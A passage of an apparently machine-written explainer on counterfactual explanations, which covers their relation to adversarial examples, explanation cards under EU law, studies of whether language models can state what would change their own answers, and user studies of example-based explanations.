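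They also compared the methods on real records, including census data for predicting income and court data for predicting bail decisions. Some searches were unrestricted, while others worked inside a generative model to keep the results realistic. For neural networks, the table gives the average rank correlation between the changes two methods made to the same person's record. A value of 1 means both methods ranked the feature changes in the same order.

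| Counterfactual search | Attack | Bail | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | DeepFool (unrestricted) | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Unrestricted | Carlini and Wagner (unrestricted) | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Unrestricted | Realistic | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Realistic | DeepFool (unrestricted) | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Realistic | Carlini and Wagner (unrestricted) | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Realistic | Realistic | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Restricting the search to realistic inputs mattered more than whether the method was meant to explain or to attack. However, Pawelczyk and colleagues let every feature change, including ones like age that a tool for advising applicants would normally hold fixed. They also counted any change of label as a successful attack, even if the new label was correct.

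### Only some counterfactuals are mistakes

In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) argues that the main difference between the two is that an adversarial example must be misclassified. He imagines a classifier that correctly labels every input that has a correct label. For a picture of a 3, the nearest input with a different label might be a 9 that looks much like it. That 9 is a counterfactual, but the classifier has no adversarial examples because it never mislabels an input.

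He defines the two as follows, for a query x and a measure of distance d:

- A counterfactual is an input c with class(c) ≠ class(x) for which d(c, x) is as small as possible.
- An adversarial is an input a with class(a) ≠ class(x) and d(a, x) < ε, where class(a) is also not the correct label of a.

The distance limit ε is as large as the attacker can tolerate, so an adversarial example does not have to be the nearest one. Freiesleben is stricter about how close a counterfactual must be, because a case farther away may include changes that made no difference. Suppose a lender ignores sex when it decides on loans, but shows a woman it refused the case of an approved man with a higher income. She could easily conclude that her sex had counted against her.

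In his loan example, the application form asks about pets, and an applicant gets the loan by claiming two more than she has, which doesn't change her ability to repay. A higher salary could also get her the loan, but it might make her a safer borrower too. Both changes cross the decision boundary, but only the higher salary is likely to bring her nearer to the true class boundary.

Freiesleben also explains why the same search finds mostly misclassified inputs with photographs and fewer with loan records. The training photographs are a tiny part of all possible images, and those from different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore probably unlike anything the classifier has learned from, so the classifier's label for it is unreliable. Loan records have fewer features with simpler relations between them, and counterfactual methods for such data often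 change only a few features or check that similar records exist in the data. Adversarial examples therefore fit the description of a counterfactual only loosely, and how often the two coincide depends on the data and the classifier.

Freiesleben's test is hard to apply where nobody knows the correct label, as with a made-up loan applicant, who will never repay or default. He accepts that an input without a correct label cannot count as adversarial, and he suggests asking instead whether the change affects anything that causes the outcome. This works for a feature like pet ownership, but it is much harder to say what a single pixel causes.

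### What an invisible change can teach

Browne and Swift argue that whether a boundary case is informative depends on whether its features mean anything to people. An applicant understands what it would take to have a higher income. But explaining the label "building" by the redness of one pixel wouldn't help a viewer understand the label, even if the explanation were true.

Wachter and colleagues give two other reasons why counterfactuals explain and adversarial examples do not. First, they argue that attacks use unsuitable measures of distance, which spread tiny changes over many pixels. Browne and Swift reply with an experiment in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to give an image at least one wrong label. That change is as sparse as possible and visible to people, but it still explains nothing. Second, Wachter and colleagues argue that adversarial images are not possible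 in the real world. But other researchers have printed such images and photographed them with cheap cameras, and the classifier still mislabeled them.

Browne and Swift would prefer a counterfactual about the network's internal units. In their made-up example, a network labels an image "building" because a unit that usually responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32, and at 0.87 the label would have been "car". But units with such a clear meaning seemed to be the exception. For example, one unit that researchers had examined responded to cats, foxes and cars.

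Freiesleben doubts that meaningful features separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Other researchers had attacked classifiers of loan-type data through features that experts considered irrelevant, and had made image counterfactuals that people could understand without interpreting any internal units. He also doubts that a better measure of distance would be enough. An adversarial image can look almost identical to the original, so it will be close to the original under any measure that matches human judgement, and the search will still find it.

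The objection's weakest premise is that people learn nothing they can use. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels is accurate information about the classifier's sensitivity, because it shows how close the photograph is to the boundary. Someone deciding whether to let the classifier run unsupervised would want to know this, even though the pattern is no reason for calling the photograph a whale and nobody could act on it as advice.

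Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and how much more can be learned from the pattern depends on the answer. Freiesleben reviews several theories. According to one, adversarial examples occupy regions that real inputs almost never reach, so they show little about how the classifier handles ordinary photographs. According to another, they depend on patterns that help predict the label but that people do not use and small changes easily destroy. If the second theory is right, the network relies on the same patterns for ordinary photographs, and the adversarial example would be a good explanation for anyone who could see those patterns.

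### True and false counterfactuals

When a classifier labels a query correctly, we can call a counterfactual true if the correct label changes along with the classifier's, and false if only the classifier's changes. Freiesleben reproduces pictures of both kinds. In a true one, the classifier switches between a 6 and a 5 depending on the line at the lower left, as a person would. In a false one, a few stray dots around a 0 make a classifier read it as a 5.

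False counterfactuals can be the more useful kind for finding faults. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes networks that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and wolves by snow in the background. This is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a clue that happens to go with the right answer in its training data, and ordinary tests often miss it. In another case, pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so a network for detecting it in chest X-rays used markers that differed between hospitals.

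Suppose that changing only the hospital marker on a pneumonia patient's X-ray makes a network label the patient healthy. This counterfactual is false because the patient is still ill, and it doesn't help a doctor understand what is wrong with the lungs. But it shows an engineer that the network uses the marker. A true counterfactual, with clear lungs, would not have revealed this, because a good network would also change its answer.

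Engineers can then repair the network with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, a method that adds the counterfactuals to the training data. If X-rays of pneumonia keep that label whatever marker they carry, the marker stops being a useful clue. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting shortcuts in image classifiers when training data was scarce and the shortcuts were very strong. This method improved performance on new data most consistently, and it was the only one that did not need someone to record which training pictures contained the misleading clue. Bender had helped to develop it, so a comparison by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

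The altered X-ray shows only that the marker determined the label of that X-ray. To conclude that the network depends on markers in general, the engineer has to assume that the network treats other X-rays the same way.

### From one case to its neighbours

Loan applicants make similar assumptions. For example, Günther and colleagues describe a hypothetical 32-year-old who expected that extra savings and being two years older would not hurt the application. They identify three such assumptions. In their notation, f is the score, t is the approval threshold, x₀ is the applicant and x_C is the counterfactual.

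Monotonicity means that going further than the suggested change never takes f below t. That is, f(x_C + λe) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0, where e is one unit of a feature. The invented lender satisfies this for both features.

Suppose that a second lender uses the same formula but also refuses anyone with an income from $50,000 to $55,000. It may have had a few bad loans in that range and fitted its rule too closely to them. It tells the applicant at (4, 2), truthfully, that it would have approved her on $48,000. She finds a job that pays $52,000, applies again and is refused again. Günther and colleagues found a milder version of this in a random forest of 20 trees trained to predict high incomes from census data. For one person, increasing the hours worked reversed the prediction, but increasing them further reversed it back.

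A counterfactual is stable if the advice still works after small changes in any of the features. Each feature must have a range of values, with the counterfactual's value strictly inside it, such that the classifier approves everyone whose features all fall within these ranges. For the first lender and the counterfactual (4.8, 2), the ranges could be incomes above $47,800 and savings above $1,970. The second lender's counterfactual is also stable, but its income range ends at $50,000.

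The third assumption, stability around the input, is that everyone whose values fall within certain ranges around the applicant's is refused now and would be approved after making the same change. At the first lender, an extra $8,000 of income is enough for anyone who earns between $39,800 and $44,000 and has between $1,980 and $2,400 in savings. It is not enough for a colleague who earns $38,000 and has $2,000 saved, though he might well think the advice applies to him.

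The smallest change that reverses a decision leaves the new decision unstable. For the refused applicant, that change leads to the nearest boundary point, (4.48, 2.36). If her income or savings then fell by a dollar, she would lose the approval. Advice that someone can rely on therefore has to aim slightly past the boundary.

### How much a single point rules out

A loan applicant who knew that her lender used a simple weighted sum could safely infer a lot from one counterfactual, but usually she doesn't know what the lender uses. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, address this situation. They count an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the classifier might behave, given the classifiers that someone considers plausible.

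To make this precise, take the set of plausible scoring functions that agree with the classifier about the query, and the smaller set that also fit the explanation. The explanation is informative if the smaller set is less flexible. The measure of flexibility is the Rademacher complexity:

R(F) = average over x and σ of [the largest value of (σ₁g(x₁) + ... + σₙg(xₙ)) / n for any g in F]

Here the x's are n inputs drawn at random, and each σ is +1 or -1, decided by a coin toss. R measures how well the best function in the set can give high scores to the inputs with σ = +1 and low scores to those with σ = -1. R is highest when the set contains a function that does this for every combination of signs.

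Suppose the applicant considers every continuous function with scores between 0 and 1 plausible, and she learns that the lender would approve her at x_C. A continuous function can pass through any finite number of chosen points, and the random inputs almost never include x_C. So whatever scores the coins determine for those inputs, some plausible function gives those scores and also approves x_C. This means R is the same with the explanation as without it, so the counterfactual is uninformative.

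The same reasoning applies to any finite list of cases. If every continuous function is plausible, even the pair at $47,000 and $48,000 doesn't rule out any way the classifier might treat the people in between.

Monotonicity alone doesn't help either. If the lender guarantees approval for every higher income at the same savings, the guarantee covers only a line on the graph, and a random applicant almost never falls exactly on that line. This argument assumes continuous features. With a few yes-or-no features, many people can share the same values, so one case may represent a large group.

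Stability does help. If the lender guarantees approval throughout a box around x_C, there is some chance that all the random inputs fall in the box and all the coin flips reward low scores. Functions that fit the guarantee must still score at least t there, while the others can go down to 0. R is therefore smaller with the guarantee. Günther and colleagues prove in their paper on explanation cards that either kind of stability makes a counterfactual informative.

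An explanation may pass this test and still be nearly useless. With a threshold of 0.5, one random input, and a box that contains 1% of applicants, the guarantee reduces R by only 0.0025. An explanation that fails the test describes nothing beyond its own cases.

The other remedy is to assume simpler classifiers. Günther, Szabados and colleagues show that counterfactuals become informative for suitably restricted classes, such as functions that change slowly or decision trees of limited depth. For instance, the first lender's score never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance. If an applicant knew this and knew that (4.8, 2) scores 0.04 above the threshold, she could be sure that every applicant within 0.04 of that point would get a loan. If only income varies, that distance is $400. A counterfactual exactly on the boundary would give her no such margin, because its score is not above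 the threshold.

The proof that counterfactuals are uninformative treats a counterfactual as a single approved point and ignores that it may be the nearest one. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) point out in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that if x_C is the nearest input with a different label, then every input closer to the query must have the query's label. For the refused applicant, the nearest boundary point is 0.6 away, so the lender would refuse everyone within 0.6 of her. This is a semi-factual covering a whole disc of applicants, but it still shows only a single point on the approved side.

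Few methods for generating counterfactuals guarantee finding the nearest one. One way to measure the effect of missing it is sufficiency, which Dasgupta and colleagues define as the share of cases covered by an explanation that get the same label as the query. If the applicant took the approved record at (5, 2) to be the nearest approval, she would expect a refusal for everyone within 1.00 of her. If applicants were spread evenly over the graph, about 86% of those within that distance would be refused. The figure would change with a different mix of applicants, so an explanation that is accurate for one bank's customers may be less accurate for another's.

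Dasgupta and colleagues also measure consistency, which is how often people who receive the same explanation get the same label. This is hard to check for counterfactuals because nearly everyone gets a different one. They prove that when no explanation repeats, a perfectly consistent method can look the same on any finite sample as one that is consistent only half the time. Grouping counterfactuals by which features go up or down can get around this problem, but it ignores how much the features change.

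### Explanation cards

A lender can work out the ranges itself and include them with its advice, so that applicants don't have to guess. Günther and colleagues call the result an explanation card. The second lender's card might read: "We would have approved you with an income of $48,000. This also holds for incomes from $47,500 to $50,000 and above $55,000, as long as your savings do not fall."

They made a real one with the South German Credit dataset, using a decision tree they had trained to predict credit risk. The tree refused an applicant with no savings, and the counterfactual was to open a savings account and put in 100 German marks. The card adds the following information:

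- The advice holds for any savings above 100 marks, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account.
- Housing and other credits make no difference.
- Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision.
- The same advice applies to similar applicants who are under 26.5 years old, have no checking account, and have savings of less than 100 marks.

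Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could undo the benefit of saving. A second card, for a tree that predicts income, is similarly surprising. Its advice to someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours. The advice also holds for longer hours, but it is not guaranteed to hold with a qualification above a master's.

Decision trees make the ranges easy to find. A tree sorts each applicant through a series of conditions, such as whether savings exceed 100 marks, until it reaches a final branch with a label. Günther and colleagues proceed in three steps:

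1. Collect the conditions on the way to the counterfactual's final branch. The tree approves everyone who meets them all, so they give the ranges in which the advice is stable.
2. Collect the conditions on the way to the applicant's own final branch, where the tree refuses everyone.
3. Subtract the suggested change from the approved ranges, and keep the overlap with the refused ones. Everyone in the overlap can follow the same advice.

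For example, suppose a tree refuses incomes up to $47,500 and approves those between $47,500 and $50,000. An applicant on $40,000 would be approved with an extra $8,000. Subtracting $8,000 from both ends of the approved range gives $39,500 to $42,000. The tree refuses everyone in that lower range, and the same advice to earn $8,000 more would work for all of them.

The ranges are cautious, since a neighbouring branch may also lead to approval. A random forest or neural network has no single final branch that would give these ranges, and Günther and colleagues made their counterfactual cards only for trees. For a complicated classifier, the safe ranges may be tiny. The card then gives little practical advice, but it at least shows the applicant that she should not rely on the counterfactual. The ranges also apply only to the present classifier, which the bank may have replaced by the time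 she has saved the money. Günther and colleagues leave testing whether the cards prevent misunderstandings to later work, although other researchers have tested a related format, regional counterfactuals, on users.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to an explanation of fully automated decisions about them. In a 2025 case concerning the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet (C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice indicated that it could be enough to tell a person to what extent different data about them would have led to a different result. An explanation card comes closer to showing this than a single counterfactual, which gives only one change that would have altered the result, because the card includes the ranges within which the result holds.

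Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. People can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision if it was made using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, has legal or similarly serious effects on them, and in their view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation unless other EU law already gives them this right. Under the original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but those requirements do not include Article 86.

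Günther and colleagues suggest that the company supplying the system could provide explanation cards, which the bank would then use to write its explanation to the applicant. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, are sceptical of relying on post-hoc explanation algorithms where the two sides have opposing interests. A lender that wants to avoid a complaint can choose among many correct counterfactuals, and if one changes the applicant's income and another her race, it can show her only the first. She could learn from a card where the advice about income holds, but not that the lender had left out the counterfactual about race. Bordt and colleagues want lawmakers to be more explicit about what duties to explain are meant to achieve, because other mechanisms can often achieve it better.

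## Language models asked for their own boundary cases

A bank that wants to give a refused applicant a counterfactual has to search for one. Someone using a language model, a network trained to continue text, can ask it what would have changed its answer. The reply usually sounds sensible, but it may not be true. The generators described earlier test each candidate on the classifier, while a model replying in a chat normally writes its counterfactual without running the changed input.

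### How a prompt makes a classifier

A language model computes a score for every token (a small unit of text) that could come next. Suppose a prompt gives a person's age and education, asks whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year, and allows two answers. A program can compare the scores of the two answers or let the model reply. Either way, every combination of age and education gets one of two labels, so the prompted model is a classifier with a decision boundary, even though nobody trained it for this task.

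When a classifier uses only a few features, anyone can map its decision boundary from outside by asking it to label every point on a grid. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) did this in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They tested in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from labelled examples in its prompt. Each example was a point with two numerical features. The grid had 50 points on each side, so one map took 2,500 queries.

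Even when a straight line separated the two classes, the maps had ragged edges and isolated patches of one label inside the other. Larger models did not have smoother boundaries, and GPT-4o's map was patchy too. More examples made the models more accurate without removing the patches. Reordering the same examples or renaming the classes also moved the boundary.

Patches make boundary cases harder to interpret. The nearest input with a different label may lie in a small patch, and changing the input slightly more in the same direction may bring back the original label. This happened to the applicant whose new salary fell into the second lender's refused band.

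### Overshooting and falling short

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, built three tables to check the counterfactuals that models give for their own predictions. Each table contains every combination of a few listed values.

| Prediction | Features | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | age, education | 1,920 |
| House price above $1,500,000 | area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 |
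| Heart disease | age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 |

The researchers collected a prediction for every row from each of seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. They then asked each model to revise every row so that it would have given the other answer, which produced a self-generated counterfactual. The predictions didn't have to be correct, because the aim was to find each model's own boundary.

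Any permitted revision is a row of the table that the model has already labelled in a separate conversation, so looking up the label shows whether the counterfactual is valid. The table also contains the nearest row with the other label, so the researchers knew the smallest change that would have changed the label.

They measured closeness by Gower's distance:

distance(x, x') = average over features of (difference between x and x' / range of the feature)

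For example, one model started from a house with 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors, which it had priced above $1,500,000. To get a lower price, it proposed 2,000 square feet, one bedroom, two bathrooms and two floors. The four differences, each as a share of that feature's range, are 0.63, 0, 0.67 and 0.33, and the distance is their average, 0.41. If the nearest house with the lower label were 0.05 away, the excess distance would be 0.36. An excess of 1 would mean overshooting by the full range of every feature.

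The researchers used two prompts. In one, they asked for a revision that would change the answer. In the other, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to calculate the distance. The table gives averages over the seven models, with excess distance counted only for valid answers.

| Prediction | Valid, asked freely | Valid, asked for smallest | Excess, asked freely | Excess, asked for smallest |
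|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| House price | 96% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.02 |

When asked for counterfactuals without further constraints, o3 always gave valid ones, but it overshot by an average of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. To turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1,500,000, it chose the largest house in the table in 46% of cases. That house is closer to a prototype of an expensive house than to a boundary case, and it doesn't show where the model's answer changes.

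When asked for the smallest change, the models mostly changed too little. The small excess distances in the last column overstate their precision, because the average leaves out failures and a tiny edit tends to succeed only if the original row was already close to the boundary. The share of answers that were exactly minimal rose from 2.9% to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any table. On the income table, the larger DeepSeek model found the smallest change less often when asked for it, in 4.2% of cases instead of 19.7%.

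A counterfactual that changes the input more than necessary is true but uninformative. If the change is too small to alter the prediction, the counterfactual is false. A doctor who is wrongly told that slightly lower blood pressure would have changed a patient's prediction from high risk to low may choose the wrong treatment.

### Looking for the cause

Mayne and colleagues tried twenty wordings of each request on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and none produced counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal. The trade-off persisted with three other distance measures, including the one Wachter and colleagues recommend. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens more random, barely changed the results.

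Another possible cause is an unstable boundary. If the labels changed from one conversation to the next, a counterfactual might be invalid only by chance. The researchers asked Llama the income question in fifty wordings and raised the temperature to increase variation. The labels were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid in all fifty versions. This boundary was much steadier than the ones Zhao and colleagues mapped, perhaps because the model's training had covered education and pay, whereas their points were bare numbers. However, the test covered only one model and the simplest of the three tables.

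Poor distance calculations may also have held back some models, but they cannot explain why only 40% of o3's smallest changes to houses were valid. In 1,000 trials, o3 always picked the nearest of four houses by Gower's distance. The two DeepSeek models were right at least 98% of the time, and the other four models were right 58% to 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The remaining ability is self-prediction, which means telling what label the model would give to a changed input. The researchers read thirty of the reasoning texts that the larger DeepSeek model wrote before answering. In them, the model compared distances correctly, but it reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general and never tried to predict its own label.

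Mayne and colleagues then gave the model a six-step plan. It had to propose a revision, predict its own answer to that revision in a new conversation, and move the revision closer to the original input if the answer would change or farther away if not. After at least five candidates, it had to choose the closest one that it expected to work. This resembles the search methods described earlier, except that a guess replaces each run of the classifier. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the guesses were often wrong. They suggest that ordinary training doesn't teach models this skill because it never rewards them for predicting how they would answer elsewhere.

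### Sums, reviews and medical cases

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models on six datasets of more varied texts. In one school maths problem, Ken puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and finally doubles the weight with gummy worms. A Llama model correctly answered 16. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26 in a fresh conversation. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

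On such maths problems, between 0% and 13% of the counterfactuals were valid, depending on the model. This test is harder than changing a yes to a no because the answer has to be one particular number. The models also had to answer without showing their working, so some failures may be mistakes in solving the revised problem.

The researchers also checked these counterfactuals within the same conversation, which still contained the original answer and the request for a different one. This often changed the result greatly.

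| Model | Task | Valid in a new conversation | Valid in the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | Maths problems | 0% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Income | 67% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Decisions such as loans | 90% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | Film reviews | 92% | 54% |

A check in the same conversation is nearly worthless because the model can repeat the requested number without solving the problem.

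Larger models are much better at editing short texts so that their own label changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten Llama and Qwen models for minimal edits to film reviews and to texts from which a given statement did or did not follow. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own label 4% of the time, and the largest model's did so 89% of the time. Across all the tests, each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in this rate.

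The edited texts also stayed fairly close to the originals. This doesn't necessarily contradict the trade-off, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original survived, not whether a smaller edit would have been enough. In their illustration, a review calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging, and the counterfactual calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. The label changes, but readers can't tell which of the three criticisms mattered. When the models had to list the words behind their label first and then change only those, their edits were usually smaller but not reliably more valid.

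Models had more trouble producing counterfactuals for clinical questions. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models produced 900, and only 25.3% were valid. MedGemma, a medical model, succeeded about 65% of the time, so the other five averaged about 17%. The most common failure was a medically reasonable edit that left the answer unchanged. In another 26% of failures, the model changed the case too much.

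Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, all from April 2025 or earlier, and the Llama and Qwen models are older than the rest. Neither 2026 study compares models' counterfactuals with the nearest possible ones, so it is unclear whether the strongest current models would also fail that test.

### Explanations that help with prediction

A model may be unable to locate its boundary and still give useful reasons for an answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to explain their answers about patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers measured the benefit as

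gain = (accuracy with explanation - accuracy without) / (1 - accuracy without)

The gain is the fraction of errors that an explanation removes, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 0.33. The gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations gave gains 0.02 to 0.04 larger than explanations by a different model that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that an outsider lacks.

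In 5% to 15% of cases, however, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue towards four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that when the numbers were equal it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. This near miss shows that the stated principle was false, which could only be discovered by running the swapped case.

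Human readers may gain less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. When participants saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to GPT-4's next answer.

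### Training models to predict themselves

If models lack practice at predicting their own behavior, training could provide it. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) recorded how a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A". They then trained it to report whether removing the hint would change its answer. They also used moral stories and requests that the model might refuse.

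The training slightly changed the model's behaviour, so some of the recorded labels became out of date. Those cases were used to test whether the model had merely learned the labels. Its reports matched its new behaviour in 79% of them for hints, 82% for moral stories and 63% for refusals. These figures come from training that also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without that constraint, the reports matched the old behaviour better.

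Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on a much wider range of edits. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30. The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and trained two Qwen models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved substantially, including on conversations from a source they had not seen in training, and were about as good as those Claude Opus 4.8 made from reading the same conversations.

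The improvement does not seem to come from introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained one small model on data about a second, and the first predicted the second's behaviour as well as the second did after the same training. This result is in tension with the small advantage that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found for a model's own explanations, although the two studies used different models and tasks. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes a more direct remedy, using reinforcement learning to reward a model when its description of its behaviour matches what it does in a separate conversation.

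The studies by Guo and Karvonen tested yes-or-no predictions about a given edit, not the search for the smallest edit. But the six-step plan lacked reliable predictions of this kind, so a model trained this way might make the plan work.

### Checking the answer by running it

Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can query a model can simply run the counterfactual. A user should therefore treat the reply to "What would have changed your answer?" as a suggestion to test:

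1. Start a new conversation and ask the original question in the same words, with only the proposed change. Leave out the earlier answer and the explanation.
2. Ask several times, and do the same with the original input, because a model's answers can vary by chance.
3. If the answer stays the same, the counterfactual is false. Try a larger change in the same direction.
4. If the answer changes, undo the parts of the change one at a time to see which were needed, then shrink what is left.

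For the house that went from 8,000 to 2,000 square feet and also lost two bathrooms and a floor, the user would first restore the bathrooms and the floor. If the model still prices the house below $1,500,000, the smaller area alone is enough to change the label, and bisection can begin at 5,000 square feet. In steps of 500, it takes at most four tests to find two houses that differ by 500 square feet and get different labels. If the boundary is patchy, the label may also change elsewhere between 2,000 and 8,000 square feet, so it is worth testing a few more areas on either side of that pair.

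## What people learn from boundary cases

Two houses that differ by 500 square feet and get different labels show where a model's answer changes, at least for houses like them. Someone who has seen the pair may still be unable to say how the model would label a third house. Finding out takes an experiment with people, and such experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- predicting the classifier's output on new inputs
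- spotting its mistakes
- trusting it
- liking the explanation

Being able to predict a classifier's decisions, trusting it and finding an explanation convincing don't necessarily go together. The refused loan applicant might learn to predict every decision her lender makes and trust the lender less as a result. The people in Dublin who preferred KLEOR's marginal cases said which explanation they found more convincing, but nobody asked them to predict anything. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by van der Waa and others with an app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Participants who saw counterfactuals or similar examples did no better on test cases than those who saw no explanation, yet people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

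Many experimenters have shown participants the training examples most similar to the query without checking how close any of them was to the decision boundary. Results from these experiments apply only indirectly to boundary cases.

### Predicting the classifier's output

In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether an image classifier would label a picture as being about baseball. Most of the non-baseball pictures showed other sports. Participants saw three blocks of 20 pictures and learned the classifier's answer after each one. The classifier labeled 14 of the 20 pictures in each block correctly.

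In the second and third blocks, one group saw each picture with its four closest neighbours on a map based on the classifier's embedding, while the other group saw only the picture. Everyone also said whether they themselves thought the picture was about baseball.

| Block | Correct predictions, picture only | Correct predictions, with neighbours | Own labels correct, picture only | Own labels correct, with neighbours |
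|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no neighbours yet) | 12.0 of 20 | 12.3 of 20 | about 98% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 13.4 of 20 | 13.9 of 20 | about 98% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 12.8 of 20 | 14.3 of 20 | about 98% | 93.4% |

The neighbours improved people's predictions significantly in both later blocks. But someone could have scored 14 by labelling the pictures correctly and assuming the classifier would do the same. The group with neighbours barely beat that score in the last block, and the other group never reached it.

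The neighbours also made people worse at labelling the pictures themselves. For one picture, 56% of those who saw the neighbours labelled it correctly, compared with 99% of those who saw it alone. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had started judging the pictures as the classifier did. This is a problem if the same person is supposed to catch the classifier's mistakes.

People did better with neighbours when most of the neighbours belonged to the class the classifier chose, and worse when few did. They may therefore have treated the neighbours as votes on each picture instead of learning a rule they could apply without neighbours. The study did not test this by removing the neighbours again in a later block.

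These neighbours were similar examples, not true boundary cases. Glasgow and colleagues chose pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so some were probably close to the boundary, but they did not measure the distance. The map also reduced 4,096 numbers per picture to two, discarding a lot of information about which pictures the classifier treats as alike.

### When chosen examples beat random ones

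Bayesian Teaching is a method that chooses examples by their expected effect on a learner. It simulates a person with a second model and favours examples that would lead this simulated learner to the classifier's answer:

P(E) ∝ L(y | x, E)

Here x is the target picture, y is the label the classifier gave it, and E is a set of examples. L is the probability that the simulated learner gives x the label y after learning from E. If L is twice as high for one set as for another, the method is twice as likely to choose the first set.

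*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on 631 people. Each person saw about 150 photographs and guessed which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", a neural network had given each one. The network was wrong about two thirds of them. Some participants also saw four example photographs, two from each class. These were either examples that the method rated as helpful or "random" ones, which ranged evenly from misleading to helpful. Some saw heat maps of the pixels that most influenced the network's choice of label, with or without examples.

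Without an explanation, people mostly assumed the network would agree with them. They correctly predicted its answer for 85% of the photographs it labelled correctly, but for only 33% of those it got wrong. With helpful examples and heat maps, the figures were 79% and 44%. Their overall accuracy rose from 50% to 55%, though guessing at random between two labels would also give 50%.

The heat maps account for most of the improvement on the network's mistakes. When Yang and colleagues compared everyone who saw examples with everyone who did not, they found no significant difference, whether the network was right or wrong. Compared with random examples, helpful ones roughly doubled the odds of a correct prediction when the network was right, but had no significant advantage when it was wrong.

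If helpful examples are much better than random ones, but examples on average are no better than none, then the worse random examples probably did some harm. A system that shows people unselected examples could therefore leave them worse off than one that shows none. Examples helped most when the classes were unfamiliar and the network was right, perhaps because they taught people what the classes look like. In a separate test, people slightly preferred the helpful examples to the random ones.

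The examples came from both classes, as a pair of boundary cases does, but the method did not choose them for being close to the boundary. The experiment supports choosing examples to suit the learner, but it does not show whether boundary cases are the right choice.

### Spotting mistakes

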